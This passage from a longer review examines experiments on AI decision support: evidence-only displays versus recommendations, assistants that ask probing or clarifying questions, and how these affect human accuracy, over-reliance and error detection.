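In the house-price experiment, the evidence was on the screen from the start. The evaluative group in the income experiment had to click to see it, and more than a third of the group skipped some of it. That could explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because Kornowicz also had a group that saw the evidence immediately. That group's estimates weren't significantly better than those of people who had no help or who also saw a recommendation.

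The share of wrong predictions probably mattered more. The house-price model was wrong half the time, so people could gain a lot by not copying it. The income model was right in about three quarters of cases, and its Brier score of 0.178 was only a little better than the 0.200 that people scored when working alone. Following it did little harm, and even perfect use of its advice would have brought only a small gain.

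The evidence was also harder to use in the income experiment. Six facts about a house fit into a simple chart, and most people have some idea what makes a house expensive. Twenty facts about a stranger take longer to weigh, and several, such as height or life satisfaction, have no obvious link to income. Kornowicz added written descriptions because people in a pretest had struggled with bar charts like those in the house-price experiment, but they made the evidence longer to read.

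### Newer tests

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) again compared evidence with recommendations, this time with 290 people in the UK. Participants looked at 16 words and decided whether a given theme connected some of them. The AI was right 70% of the time. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

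Benk and Miller also measured how much evidence people needed before they said that a theme was present. Two people can be equally accurate overall even if one tends to accept false themes and the other tends to miss real ones. People who saw recommendations set a lower threshold than people without AI, which could mean more false accusations in a criminal investigation. People who saw only evidence didn't set a detectably lower threshold than people without AI.

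The threshold fell by 0.19 with a plain recommendation and by 0.09 with evidence alone, but each estimate has a standard error of 0.06, so the two effects may not differ. People without AI were also very reluctant to say that a theme was present. Their threshold was about 1.16 on a scale where 0 is neutral, so a small reduction may have corrected excessive caution. However, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also reports that advice makes people readier to commit to an answer, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid to be accurate.

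Professionals may use evidence differently from people recruited online. Mastrianni and colleagues asked 35 clinicians who treat serious injuries to decide, under time pressure, whether simulated patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians had no AI for some patients and, for the rest, a display that organised the incoming information, sometimes followed by a recommendation. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the information and a recommendation as with no AI. With the information alone they were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither display slowed the clinicians down.

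The difference between the two displays was also within the range of chance, so it is not clear evidence for giving a recommendation. The recommendation appeared only at the end, after clinicians had given most of their final answers, and until then both displays worked in the same way. Even so, the final answers given before that point were right 64% of the time in the recommendation condition and 55% of the time with information alone. Part of this gap arises because the early answers exclude those of clinicians who later corrected a mistake. The rest is very unlikely to come from the recommendation, because the clinicians who answered early had not yet seen it.

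In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, pilots over-relied less on support given throughout the flight than on recommendations, and they accepted it more readily. Adding recommendations to that support made their decisions faster. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this result and reports the team's own study of 21 people choosing investments. One assistant recommended funds, while another asked people to write down their reasoning and then commented on it. The comments led to slightly better portfolios, but the recommendations offered more new ideas and took less effort. Participants split evenly over which assistant they preferred.

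People do read evidence when it bears directly on the question. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people check factual claims with an AI that gave a verdict and two documents as evidence. Participants rated the documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. In early sessions, when they only had to say if a claim was true, people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task to get them to consider its verdict. The documents were about the claim itself, whereas a chart of how a person's height affected a model's estimate mostly describes the model, which may be why Kornowicz's participants got so little from it.

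Convenience also affects whether people check the evidence. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, people had to follow links to see an AI's sources, and they opened at least one only 22–28% of the time.

An evaluative tool can also include a prediction. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports on an 18-month study of a Norwegian hospital project to predict cerebral palsy from videos of infants. The clinicians trusted the system once a simple graph let them compare its predictions with their own assessments. They saw each prediction only after they had decided on further treatment, so the system couldn't influence that decision. The study covered three clinicians and nine infants. It shows what made the system acceptable to the clinicians, but not whether it improved their judgment.

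### The case for giving the answer

A recommendation may be easier to judge if it comes with a good explanation. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, using logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Each of 80 people answered ten questions and always saw the AI's answer, which the researchers had set to be right 60% of the time.

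People who saw only the model's answer got 48.5% of the questions right, fewer than if they had accepted every answer. Those who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT-5 got 72.5% right, compared with 55.5% for those shown explanations by human experts and 47.0% for those shown the probability the model gave each option. The model's explanations made people more likely both to accept its right answers (89% instead of 63%) and to correct its wrong ones (48% instead of 28%).

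Explaining a wrong answer helps people reject it, probably because an LSAT question contains everything they need to check the reasoning. The experiment had only 20 people per group, and none of them worked from evidence without the AI's answer. It therefore shows that a recommendation with a good explanation can work well, but not that it works better than evidence alone.

Working alone, people solved 24.6% of visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing picture in a pattern. With the AI's answer, they solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and no form of explanation made a significant difference. In a smaller study with similar puzzles, explanations made people more confident but not more accurate. People this weak at a task do much worse if a designer withholds the AI's answer.

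In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 exam-style questions, and after each saw an AI's answer with links to medical sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

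Requiring the physicians to answer first was a form of cognitive forcing, but it didn't prevent over-reliance. When physicians had started out right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so those already inclined to accept the answer may have judged them more generously. But the result is still a problem for any design that relies on evidence to protect people from errors, because a source that seems to support a wrong answer could mislead a physician even if the AI never stated the answer. Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw only the sources, so we can't tell how many of the 110 corrections physicians would have made, or how many of the 23 mistakes they would have avoided,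 without the AI's answer.

The physicians also under-relied on the AI. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer only 64% of the time. The AI's own accuracy was about 88%, calculated from the results for questions with and without supporting sources. The physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer, but then nobody would have caught the AI's mistakes.

### When withholding costs more than it saves

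Withholding a recommendation helps when the AI is wrong and hurts when it is right, so the overall effect depends on how often the AI is right. The house-price experiment allows a rough estimate. On the reading most favourable to evidence, showing evidence for all three prices instead of a recommendation raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points when the model was wrong and lowered it by about seven when the model was right. If people responded the same way to a better model, the two effects would cancel out if it was right about 76% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, withholding the recommendation would lead to about four fewer correct decisions per hundred.

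This threshold comes from a single experiment with amateurs, and people would probably treat a model differently if they knew it was better. But it fits the other results fairly well. Evidence alone worked best where the model was wrong half the time, made no clear difference with models that were right 70–75% of the time, and has the least to offer with an assistant like the dermatology one. As models improve, withholding recommendations will make fewer decisions more accurate.

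The number of right decisions doesn't reflect how serious each mistake is. In a medical emergency, missing a patient who needs blood may be far worse than preparing an unnecessary transfusion, in which case a lower threshold for acting would help. The same change would be dangerous for a police analyst who has to name a suspect. Time can also matter, because the extra 20 seconds per puzzle in Benk and Miller's experiment, though trivial for one important decision, add up to more than half an hour over a hundred routine ones.

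Some decisions also have no right answer for the model to find. When the shop owner weighs a drop in fraud against 80 lost orders a week, the model can't recommend an option without assuming how much the owner cares about each. Showing the consequences of both options avoids that assumption, but it doesn't help owners who are unsure what they want. Miller accepts that evaluative AI doesn't help people judge how much an outcome matters.

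A system can give a recommendation in some cases and only evidence in others. Kornowicz cites an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which people always saw an explanation, but saw the recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be right. They thought more independently and over-relied less on the AI. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on their visual puzzles would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if they had used the AI's answer whenever it clearly favoured one option, and the person's own answer otherwise. They calculated this afterwards from the answers of 20 people, so the method needs a proper test. It also depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong, because a confident mistake would still reach the user as a recommendation.

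## Assistants that question or challenge the user's reasoning

People can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate evidence. The shop owner might know that a competitor lost customers after redesigning its website, and conclude that redesigns drive customers away. More facts about the competitor wouldn't correct this, because the mistake is generalizing from one case. An assistant can challenge that generalization with a probing question or a short criticism.

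### Rewriting an explanation as a question

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, showed 204 people short arguments about divisive social issues and asked whether the reasoning was valid. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for software designers, reproduces one of them. The argument claims that government action can't achieve equality of opportunity, and its only support is that Britain ended up repealing its 2010 Equality Bill. An AI that has detected the flaw can explain it or ask about it:

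| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Explanation (invented example) | This argument is invalid, because the failure of one British bill doesn't show that every other government action would fail. |
| Question (from the experiment, slightly reworded) | If one British bill did not lead to equality of opportunity, does it follow that no other government action could? |

Danry and colleagues compared questions like this with an AI verdict plus explanation, and with no feedback. People recognised significantly more of the flawed arguments when they saw a question than in either other condition. Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* gives figures for one argument, which blamed violent video games for aggression because one player had stabbed another. It reports that 50% of participants thought the statement was logical when they saw it alone, whereas 70% spotted the overgeneralisation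 when the AI asked about it. That suggests a gain of about 20 percentage points over no feedback, but the figures don't show how much better the question was than an explanation.

The AI in this experiment was always right, so anyone who accepted its verdicts would have judged every argument correctly. People who went wrong after seeing an explanation had rejected or ignored good advice, so the questions seem to have reduced under-reliance. That is plausible for divisive issues, where people may resist being told that an argument they like is bad. Designers usually recommend questions as a protection against over-reliance, but this experiment couldn't test whether they work that way, because the AI never made a mistake.

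A question that made people suspicious of every argument could also produce this gain in spotting flawed ones. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that the questions also made people need more information before they made up their minds. They may have reasoned more carefully, or just felt less sure.

The question about the Equality Bill also leaves a factual error uncorrected. The bill became the Equality Act 2010, which is still in force, but someone could answer the question correctly and come away believing that Britain had repealed it. This doesn't affect Danry and colleagues' result, because they asked only about logic. An assistant for everyday use, however, would have to check the premise as well as the reasoning.

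### Four weeks of conversations about fake news

A single question leaves little room to explore why someone believes a claim. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested longer conversations and measured whether people got better at recognising fake news by themselves. They recruited 105 adults in the US and the UK, of whom 67 passed the attention checks and completed all three sessions, which were two weeks apart.

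In each session, participants judged four news items, each a headline with a picture. Two were real and two were fakes made with AI. Participants then discussed each item with a GPT-4o chatbot for up to nine rounds and judged it again. At the end, they judged new items without the chatbot.

The chatbot could search the web, and the researchers had removed the six of 55 items that it misclassified. Its instructions were to persuade people of the truth in a conversation that let them reflect. It often asked questions, but Bezou-Vrakatseli and her co-authors wouldn't count this as joint inquiry, because the assistant was trying to persuade people of a particular conclusion.

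The assistant was persuasive, and people's accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points after the conversations. People who started out wrong changed their answer in 81% of conversations, and people who started out right kept theirs in 99%.

None of this carried over to when they worked alone. At the start of the week 4 session, before any conversation, people were 6.8 points less accurate than at the start of week 0, a drop that could be due to chance. On the new items at the end of the session, they were 15.3 points less accurate than in week 0, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all of this loss came from failing to recognise fakes, while people judged real news about as well as before.

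Rani and colleagues suggest that people had come to depend on the chatbot and stopped scrutinising suspicious items. That may be right, but every participant used the chatbot, so we don't know how people would have done without it. The researchers divided a small pool of items among the sessions, so the fakes in later sessions may have been harder. People may also have lost interest by the third session, especially towards the end of its 40 minutes. The researchers mention fatigue and say a group without AI would have helped.

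Harder items or boredom could have affected both declines, so the difference between the two, 8.5 points, is a fairer estimate of the harm from having just used the chatbot. A rough calculation from the published margins of error gives a 95% interval from a benefit of about 3 points to a harm of about 21. The experiment gives no sign that the conversations built any skill, and only weak evidence that they damaged one. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, a public summary of the experiment, goes further and says some people got worse the more they used chatbots. The experiment can't show that, because it didn't vary how much people used them.

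One published conversation may explain why people learned so little. According to the item being discussed, the World Economic Forum in Davos is a gathering of the very rich to discuss further exploitation of the financial system. The participant was 60% sure the item was fake, and asked the chatbot who runs the forum, how much money he has and why he founded it. The chatbot politely answered most of these questions. By the end the participant was 75% sure, correctly, that the item was fake, but the conversation had not covered how to recognise a made-up headline or an AI-generated picture.

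Other participants did learn a rule. One said in the first session that the chatbot had taught them nothing, and in the last that it had taught them to check a story against several credible sources. This is good advice, but participants couldn't follow it in a test that gave them only a headline and a picture. They might have done better if they had been free to search, so the experiment may not have measured a useful habit.

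### Did guiding questions help?

The chatbot's behavior varied between conversations. Rani and colleagues had a language model label the chatbot's moves, such as asking a guiding question or revealing the answer, and calculated how each move correlated with accuracy on fake items.

| What the chatbot did | Correlation with accuracy after the conversation | Correlation with accuracy on new items, alone |
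|---|---|---|
| Asked guiding questions | −0.18 | +0.29 |
| Followed up on the user's answers | −0.12 | +0.19 |
| Pointed to signs of manipulation in the picture | +0.23 | +0.18 |
| Asked how confident the user was | −0.11 | −0.42 |
| Argued the opposite side (devil's advocate) | −0.56 | −0.24 |

Only three of these correlations (−0.56, −0.42 and +0.29) are statistically significant. Guiding questions were associated with slightly worse judgments during the conversation and better ones afterwards. Li and colleagues' board-game players also showed a reversal, in that the behaviour associated with success when they had the coach was associated with worse results without it.

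Everyone used the same chatbot, and the researchers sorted the conversations afterwards. They did not compare a version built to guide people with one built to give quick answers, although MIT Media Lab's summary presents the study as a contrast between these two kinds of AI.

Guiding questions correlated most strongly (+0.46) with how accurate people were *before* the conversation. Rani and colleagues read this as a possible sign of learning over the weeks. A simpler explanation is that people who were already good at spotting fakes received more questions. The chatbot knew each person's first answer and was meant to correct wrong answers and reinforce right ones. It was therefore likely to give facts and a verdict to someone who was wrong, while it could ask someone who was right what they had noticed. People who were good at spotting fakes would also have done better on the new items whatever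 the chatbot had said. Consistent with this explanation, giving the answer away at the start correlated with lower accuracy beforehand (−0.31).

The sample is also small. The published percentages imply that each correlation is based on 48 cases, and the chatbot played devil's advocate in only six of them. The researchers looked at up to 21 moves, so about one would be expected to reach significance by chance for each measure of accuracy. The result for guiding questions is barely significant (p = 0.047). This result justifies little more than testing guiding questions in a proper experiment.

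The chatbot also seems to have questioned people's reasoning less often after the first session. By a count of typical phrases, these questions fell from 36% in week 0 to about 26% in week 4, while people's expressions of agreement rose from 21% to 28.5%. Phrase counts are crude, since "okay" counts as agreement, but a designer who wants an assistant to keep asking questions should check the third session as well as the first.

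### Short critiques of the AI's own suggestions

Sarkar proposed an AI that acts as a provocateur, and he and three colleagues later built a modest version. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, asked 24 spreadsheet users to draw up a shortlist with AI help. Half chose among real grant applications from charities around Cambridge, aiming to prioritise children. The others chose films for a family night of bad movies.

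The AI suggested factors for ranking the list, such as grant size or a film's box-office takings. Participants could edit a factor, change its importance or add their own, and the software then re-ranked the list. For 12 of the participants, each suggested factor came with a "provocation", a critique of no more than two sentences in a yellow box. One critique was that a factor might exclude grants that help children indirectly.

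Some participants acted on the critiques directly. One broadened the keywords for a factor, and another added a new factor to narrow the list. A participant who had considered box-office takings important gave them less weight after a critique they had at first found confusing. Others changed how they saw the problem. One realised that new charities haven't had time to build a track record, and another noticed that they had been assuming a bigger grant does proportionally more good. Even a critique someone dismissed could be useful, because they had to work out what would have been relevant instead.

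Participants had less patience with critiques that stated the obvious or didn't suggest anything to do. One participant compared them to warning text that people routinely skip, and described being "used to seeing fluff". Someone who already knew the subject found that the critiques only repeated what they would have thought of anyway. Participants also expected to pay less attention when they were in a hurry or when little was at stake, as with the films. These were mostly predictions about their own behaviour. They probably read more of the critiques in the sessions than they would have at work, because a researcher asked them to inspect the suggestions and think aloud.

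The measurements don't show a clear benefit. Participants with critiques performed 155 actions in the software, and those without performed 152. The shortlists were more varied with critiques. For the charities, the median similarity between two people's shortlists was 0.30 with critiques and 0.47 without, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. For the films, it was 0.55 with critiques and 0.77 without. But only six people did each task in each condition, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

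Drosos and colleagues worry that AI suggestions push everyone towards the same choices. If they're right, more varied shortlists would be welcome. But varied shortlists aren't necessarily better ones, since six people choosing at random would also produce them. The researchers told participants that there was no correct solution, and nobody judged whether one shortlist was better than another. The study was a good way to learn how people respond to critiques. To find out whether critiques improve decisions, the researchers would have needed people such as experienced grant officers to rate the shortlists without knowing who had seen critiques.

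Drosos and colleagues also needed more participants. By their own calculation, groups of 12 gave them only a 47% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 SD), and they would have needed about 26 people per group for the usual 80% chance. From the interviews, they picked out examples of critical thinking that occurred only among people who saw critiques. These examples show that critiques can prompt such thoughts, but not how much critiques improve thinking overall.

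Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who had seen critiques agreed less that they had considered the possibility that the AI was wrong (an average of 3.1 out of 5, against 4.1). They also agreed more that the system "provides security". Perhaps they assumed that an AI which criticises its own suggestions has already found whatever is wrong with them. The questionnaires had more than 30 questions, so one or two such differences would turn up by chance, and this is only a hint. If the effect is real, it is worrying, because it would mean that people had started to over-rely on the critiques instead of the suggestions.

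### When a question steers as strongly as an answer

The Equality Bill question makes it clear that the expected answer is "no". Under the teachers' guide to probing questions, it might well count as a recommendation phrased as a question. Such a question did no harm when the AI was always right. If the AI had mistaken a sound argument for a flawed one, the same kind of question could have led people to reject good reasoning, and they might have held on to the mistake more firmly because they thought they had worked it out themselves.

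Questions can also create false memories. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions about it, five of which were misleading. A misleading question might ask for the colour of a robber's car when the robber came on foot. Immediately afterwards, people interviewed by a language-model chatbot had more than three times as many false memories as the control group.

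The researchers wrote those questions to mislead, so the result doesn't measure how often ordinary assistants ask misleading questions. It does show that a question can do harm even when the user supplies the answer. A false claim implied by a question is harder to dispute than one the assistant states outright, because the user has to notice it first.

Even a neutral question may act as a hint. A person who is asked "how sure are you?" could reasonably suspect that they have made a mistake, which might be why that question was associated with poorer judgments in the misinformation study. The choice of questions also steers people, since they will spend their time on whatever the assistant brings up. One participant in Drosos and colleagues' study wanted to recheck the whole list in case they had missed something "because of something the AI didn't ask me".

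Keeping every question vague reduces how much the assistant steers the user, but it can also make the questions less useful. Asking the shop owner whether anything else changed in the week the new page went live hardly steers them at all, but they may not think of anything. Asking whether the price rise that week could have put customers off steers them more, but it gives them something definite to check. The extra steering seems reasonable as long as prices really did rise and the assistant also asks what the figures would look like if the page were to blame.

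Researchers could measure how strongly questions steer people by having an AI make mistakes on some items, presenting each mistake as a statement to some people and as a question to others, and counting how many in each group follow it. The experiments with questions and critiques described above don't provide this comparison. Danry and colleagues used an AI that was always right, Rani and colleagues removed the items that their chatbot got wrong, and Drosos and colleagues chose tasks without right answers. Microsoft warns designers that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire and should be tested with a product's actual users, which is sensible advice given how little is known.

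### Catching this error and catching the next one

In *Designing AI Systems that Augment Human Performed vs. Demonstrated Critical Thinking*, Mei (2025) distinguishes "performed" from "demonstrated" critical thinking, a distinction similar to the one between assisted and unassisted performance. An assistant may need a different kind of conversation to correct a user's current error than to help the user avoid the next one.

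Facts seem to matter more than questions for correcting a particular belief. Rani and colleagues based their chatbot on an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 22%. The AI in that experiment asked people for their reasons and replied to those reasons with evidence. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared when the AI had to persuade people without counterevidence. Someone about to share or act on a fake story is probably better served by evidence than by guiding questions.

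People need something they can reuse to catch the next error. The Equality Bill question applies to one argument about one bill. A more general question, such as "does one example prove the rule?", would also have helped with the video-game argument and the shop owner's worry about redesigns. Older evidence suggests that general questions can have a lasting effect. Drosos and colleagues cite research by Salomon in which software that periodically asked students what kind of image they had formed from a text produced an enduring improvement in their reading comprehension.

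Prompting people to think doesn't necessarily make them suspicious of everything. Rani and colleagues cite an experiment by Bago, Rand and Pennycook in which deliberation lowered belief in false headlines but not in true ones. They also cite evidence that teaching people about common fallacies helps them detect fake news. Neither method needs a chatbot, so researchers should compare a questioning assistant with a short lesson on fallacies as well as with an AI that gives answers.

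In the most encouraging large experiment on lasting skill, the AI still gave users its answer. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that ordinary explanations justify the AI's choice but ignore what the user was thinking. In their experiment, an AI predicted the choice a person would probably make and explained how its own choice differed. Such an AI might tell the shop owner, "You may blame the new page because orders fell in the week it went live, but they fell just as much among customers who still saw the old one."

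In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved people's independent decisions more than ordinary explanations did, and their decisions were no less accurate. People may therefore have learned because the AI addressed their likely mistake, which a good probing question also does. The method depends on predicting the mistake correctly, which should be easier when the misconception is common. If an owner has an unusual reason for blaming the page, the assistant would do better to ask for that reason.

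## Clarifying questions before an answer

Designers use clarifying questions mainly to improve the answer, whether or not the questions make the user think harder. Health is an obvious place to try them, because people often don't know which details of their symptoms matter. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which accuracy was about 95% when language models read medical cases directly, but only about 35% when ordinary people described the same cases to them. Much of the gap came from details that people left out or got wrong.

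### How Google arrived at the Wayfinding AI

The Wayfinding AI is a research prototype, based on Google's Gemini model, that asks users clarifying questions. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (*Towards Better Health Conversations*, 2025) developed it through three rounds of interviews with 33 people, who each brought their own health question.

In the first round, ten people with unexplained symptoms tried two prototypes. One answered immediately and then asked questions. The other had instructions to ask at least four questions before giving any answer. Eight of the ten people preferred to wait for an answer. One person said it was more like talking to a doctor, and another was glad not to have to work out how much to tell it.

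Asking questions before answering suited people who wanted to know the cause of their symptoms. But many also wanted to know how to manage a condition, which may need no clarification. The next prototype therefore answered and asked questions in the same reply. Only one person in ten answered the questions directly, compared with nearly everyone in the first round. The replies were long, and people skimmed past the questions, which sometimes came in the middle. One person took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". But people said they liked the long answers, so shortening them wasn't an easy fix.

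In the third round, 12 people compared two layouts. One put the questions below the answer in a single column, and the other moved the answer to a panel on the right. Six people preferred the two-column layout, and four preferred the single column, which they found simpler. Nobody preferred a variant in which users had to click a button to see the answer, and some people hadn't realised there was an answer to open.

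*Towards better health conversations* (Schaekermann and Sayres, 2025) describes the resulting design, the Wayfinding AI. At each turn, it asks up to three specific questions in the left column, such as whether someone with a puzzling test result has recently had an infection, surgery or an injury. The right column shows its best answer so far, with a note that more details could improve it. After each reply, the AI explains how the new details changed the answer. People can therefore stop as soon as the answer is good enough for them.

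### The comparison with ordinary Gemini

Sayres and colleagues then had 130 American adults discuss a health question of their own with both the Wayfinding AI and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order, for at least three minutes each. None of them were health professionals. Gemini had no special instructions to ask questions, and it rarely did.

| | Wayfinding AI | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| First reply contained a clarifying question | 88% | 8% |
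| Average turns, all conversations | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Average turns, cause of symptoms | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Average turns, other health topics | 3.4 | 4.4 |

These figures come from the conversations people chose to share, 119 with the Wayfinding AI and 112 with Gemini. The difference on other health topics could be due to chance.

When people rated each assistant separately, they were more satisfied with the Wayfinding AI's helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it tailored the conversation and understood their goal, and how efficiently it got them useful information. When they compared the two directly, they preferred it on all of these except efficiency. They had no clear preference on efficiency, ease of use, or which assistant they would choose next time.

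That last result matters most for whether people would keep using an assistant that asks questions. It is less favourable than the summary by Schaekermann and Sayres, who write that users preferred the approach and that it added no undue friction. The rating for relevant questions also makes the Wayfinding AI look better than it should, because Gemini hardly asked any. The two assistants also differed in layout and training, so the questions may not fully explain the Wayfinding AI's advantage.

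### Does asking first improve the answer?

That comparison didn't test whether the answers were right, but Breda and colleagues did in a much larger trial. They randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to one of five versions of a symptom checker. One version let the user lead the conversation, much as ordinary Gemini does. Two asked questions that doctors learn to ask, such as when a symptom began and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions, using an approach based on the Wayfinding AI. One of these gave its best guesses at every turn, and the other only at the end.

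The researchers counted a result as right if the top five suggestions included the diagnosis the person reported getting from a health professional. The versions with doctors' questions were right 77.5% of the time and those that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. All four did significantly better than the user-led version, and Breda and colleagues put their average advantage at 27.6%. Getting people to give more information seems to have mattered more than which questions were asked.

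This is good evidence that asking first improves the answer, although it comes from far fewer than 13,917 people. Only 1,228 reported a diagnosis, and clinicians assessed 517 of those cases. About 40,000 people had enrolled, and most never completed a conversation. If the interviews led people with vague symptoms to quit, those who finished would have been easier to diagnose. But the researchers also left out conversations with too little information for any diagnosis. If most of those came from the user-led version, the trial understates the benefit of asking.

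The trial did not measure how carefully people examined the suggestions. A wrong diagnosis does more harm if the patient accepts it without question, and a thorough interview may make patients more likely to do so.

### A reply that fits the preference and breaks the deadline

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, kept the number of errors in the replies fixed and looked at what people did with them. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, from a set of six that included finding an apartment and booking a group dinner. Every decision had three parts, each with a firm requirement and an open preference. For half the people, the assistant asked about their preferences on two of the parts before replying. The others got a reply straight away.

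In one scenario, the user wants to buy a smart lock. It must have a keypad and be installed within a week, and a neighbour must be able to get in for 11 daily visits to look after a cat. The assistant asks how the user wants the lock installed. Users can pay someone to install it or do it themselves, but if they do it themselves, they have to deal with a sticking door.

Suppose the user chooses to install the lock. The assistant recommends that they do it themselves, at no cost, and mentions that the mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive. This is what the user asked for, but the lock will be at least a week late. In the correct reply, the assistant also recommends self-installation and says the job can be finished within five days.

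Users could spot the mistake by comparing the reply with the list of requirements beside the chat. But the question about installation covered only who would do it, so users who check the reply for their choice will find it and may stop reading.

Each person saw one reply that met every requirement and two that each broke one. Some people saw the bracket mistake after a question about installation, and others saw it after questions about the lock and the neighbour's access. The researchers rotated all 18 mistakes in this way, so the mistakes near a question were no harder to spot than the others.

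### Feeling understood and checking less

After reading a reply, people could accept it unchanged or mark the parts they wanted changed and write a request to the assistant.

| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time deciding what to change | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |
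| Named the mistake in a faulty reply | 38% | 30% |
| "Understood what mattered to me" (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfied with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The effects are small to moderate. Reading time fell by 0.54 SD and decision time by 0.42 SD, while the share of all replies that people accepted rose by 0.38 SD. Based on the published averages, feeling understood rose by about 0.37 SD and satisfaction by about 0.26 SD. The reading times exclude the time people spent answering questions, so the whole conversation wasn't necessarily shorter.

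People who had answered clarifying questions were more likely to accept both correct replies (by 15 percentage points) and faulty ones (by 13). They seem to have become more willing to accept replies in general without getting worse at telling good ones from bad. Benk and Miller found a similar pattern with recommendations in their word puzzles.

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. When the assistant did not ask questions, it picked each preference at random, so people had more to complain about. They asked for changes as a matter of taste in 19% of cases, compared with 11% when the assistant had asked first, so some sent back a faulty reply for reasons unrelated to the fault. Whether people named the mistake is a stricter test, and the difference on that test, 38% versus 30%, could be due to chance. The evidence that questions made people miss more errors overall is therefore weaker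 than it appears from the acceptance figures.

The result is clearer for mistakes in the parts the assistant had asked about. People named only 23% of these, compared with 37% of mistakes in the part it hadn't asked about. They accepted the faulty reply unchanged in 60% of cases when the mistake was in a part it had asked about, and in 43% when it wasn't. People who got no questions named mistakes at almost the same rate as the 37%, so any loss of scrutiny seems to have been limited to the topics in the questions.

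### Why the errors near the questions got through

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. The first comes from research on how people in conversation establish that they have understood each other. One person asks, the other answers, and both move on once it is clear that the answer was understood. When users say they will install the lock themselves and then see this in the reply, they feel that installation is settled. Consistent with this, people who had answered questions reported having fewer things to keep track of.

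The second explanation is that people read a passage less critically when it suits them. The parts the assistant had asked about always matched the user's choice, while the remaining part followed a randomly chosen option. Someone who wants to install the lock themselves but sees a recommendation to pay a fitter will probably read that passage closely, and may then notice the two-week wait.

The experiment can't separate the two explanations because both predict the same pattern. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) offers some support for the second. In its experiment, 240 people ranked three shares, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had already chosen, and then ranked them again. When the AI framed the same evidence around the person's own circumstances and values, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it didn't. Tailoring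 an argument can change decisions even when the evidence stays the same. But no ranking was objectively right, so the experiment doesn't show that tailoring makes people miss errors.

In both experiments, people's behaviour changed, but their ratings of trust in the AI did not detectably change. A company that used trust surveys to look for over-reliance could easily miss it.

This matters less when the assistant makes fewer mistakes. Two thirds of the replies in Zheng and colleagues' experiment contained a mistake. If an assistant broke a requirement in only 5% of its replies and people responded as they did in the experiment, asking first would lead them to accept less than one extra faulty reply per hundred. It would also spare them about eight requests to change something that didn't suit them. That is worthwhile for dinner bookings, but perhaps not for medical advice, where one missed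 error can outweigh many small conveniences.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should check its reply most carefully on the topics it has asked about, because users are least likely to catch errors there. It could also show which requirements it has checked, or ask users to compare the plan with their requirements before they accept it. They haven't tested these ideas. The Wayfinding AI explains how the user's details changed the answer, which might make users even less likely to catch errors because it reinforces the impression that the assistant has dealt with those details.

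### How the choice of questions narrows the options

Clarifying questions also affect which options people get to consider. Economists at Bocconi University, Stanford and Reddit model this mathematically in *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026). In their model, the assistant divides the options into groups, for example by asking "meat or fish?" The user doesn't know the individual options yet, but can tell how good each group is on average, and picks the better one. The assistant then divides that group, and so on until one option is left.

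Suppose there are four restaurants, and this is how much the user would enjoy each one:

| Restaurant | Food | Style | Enjoyment (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fish | Casual | 10 |
| B | Fish | Formal | 1 |
| C | Meat | Formal | 7 |
| D | Meat | Casual | 5 |

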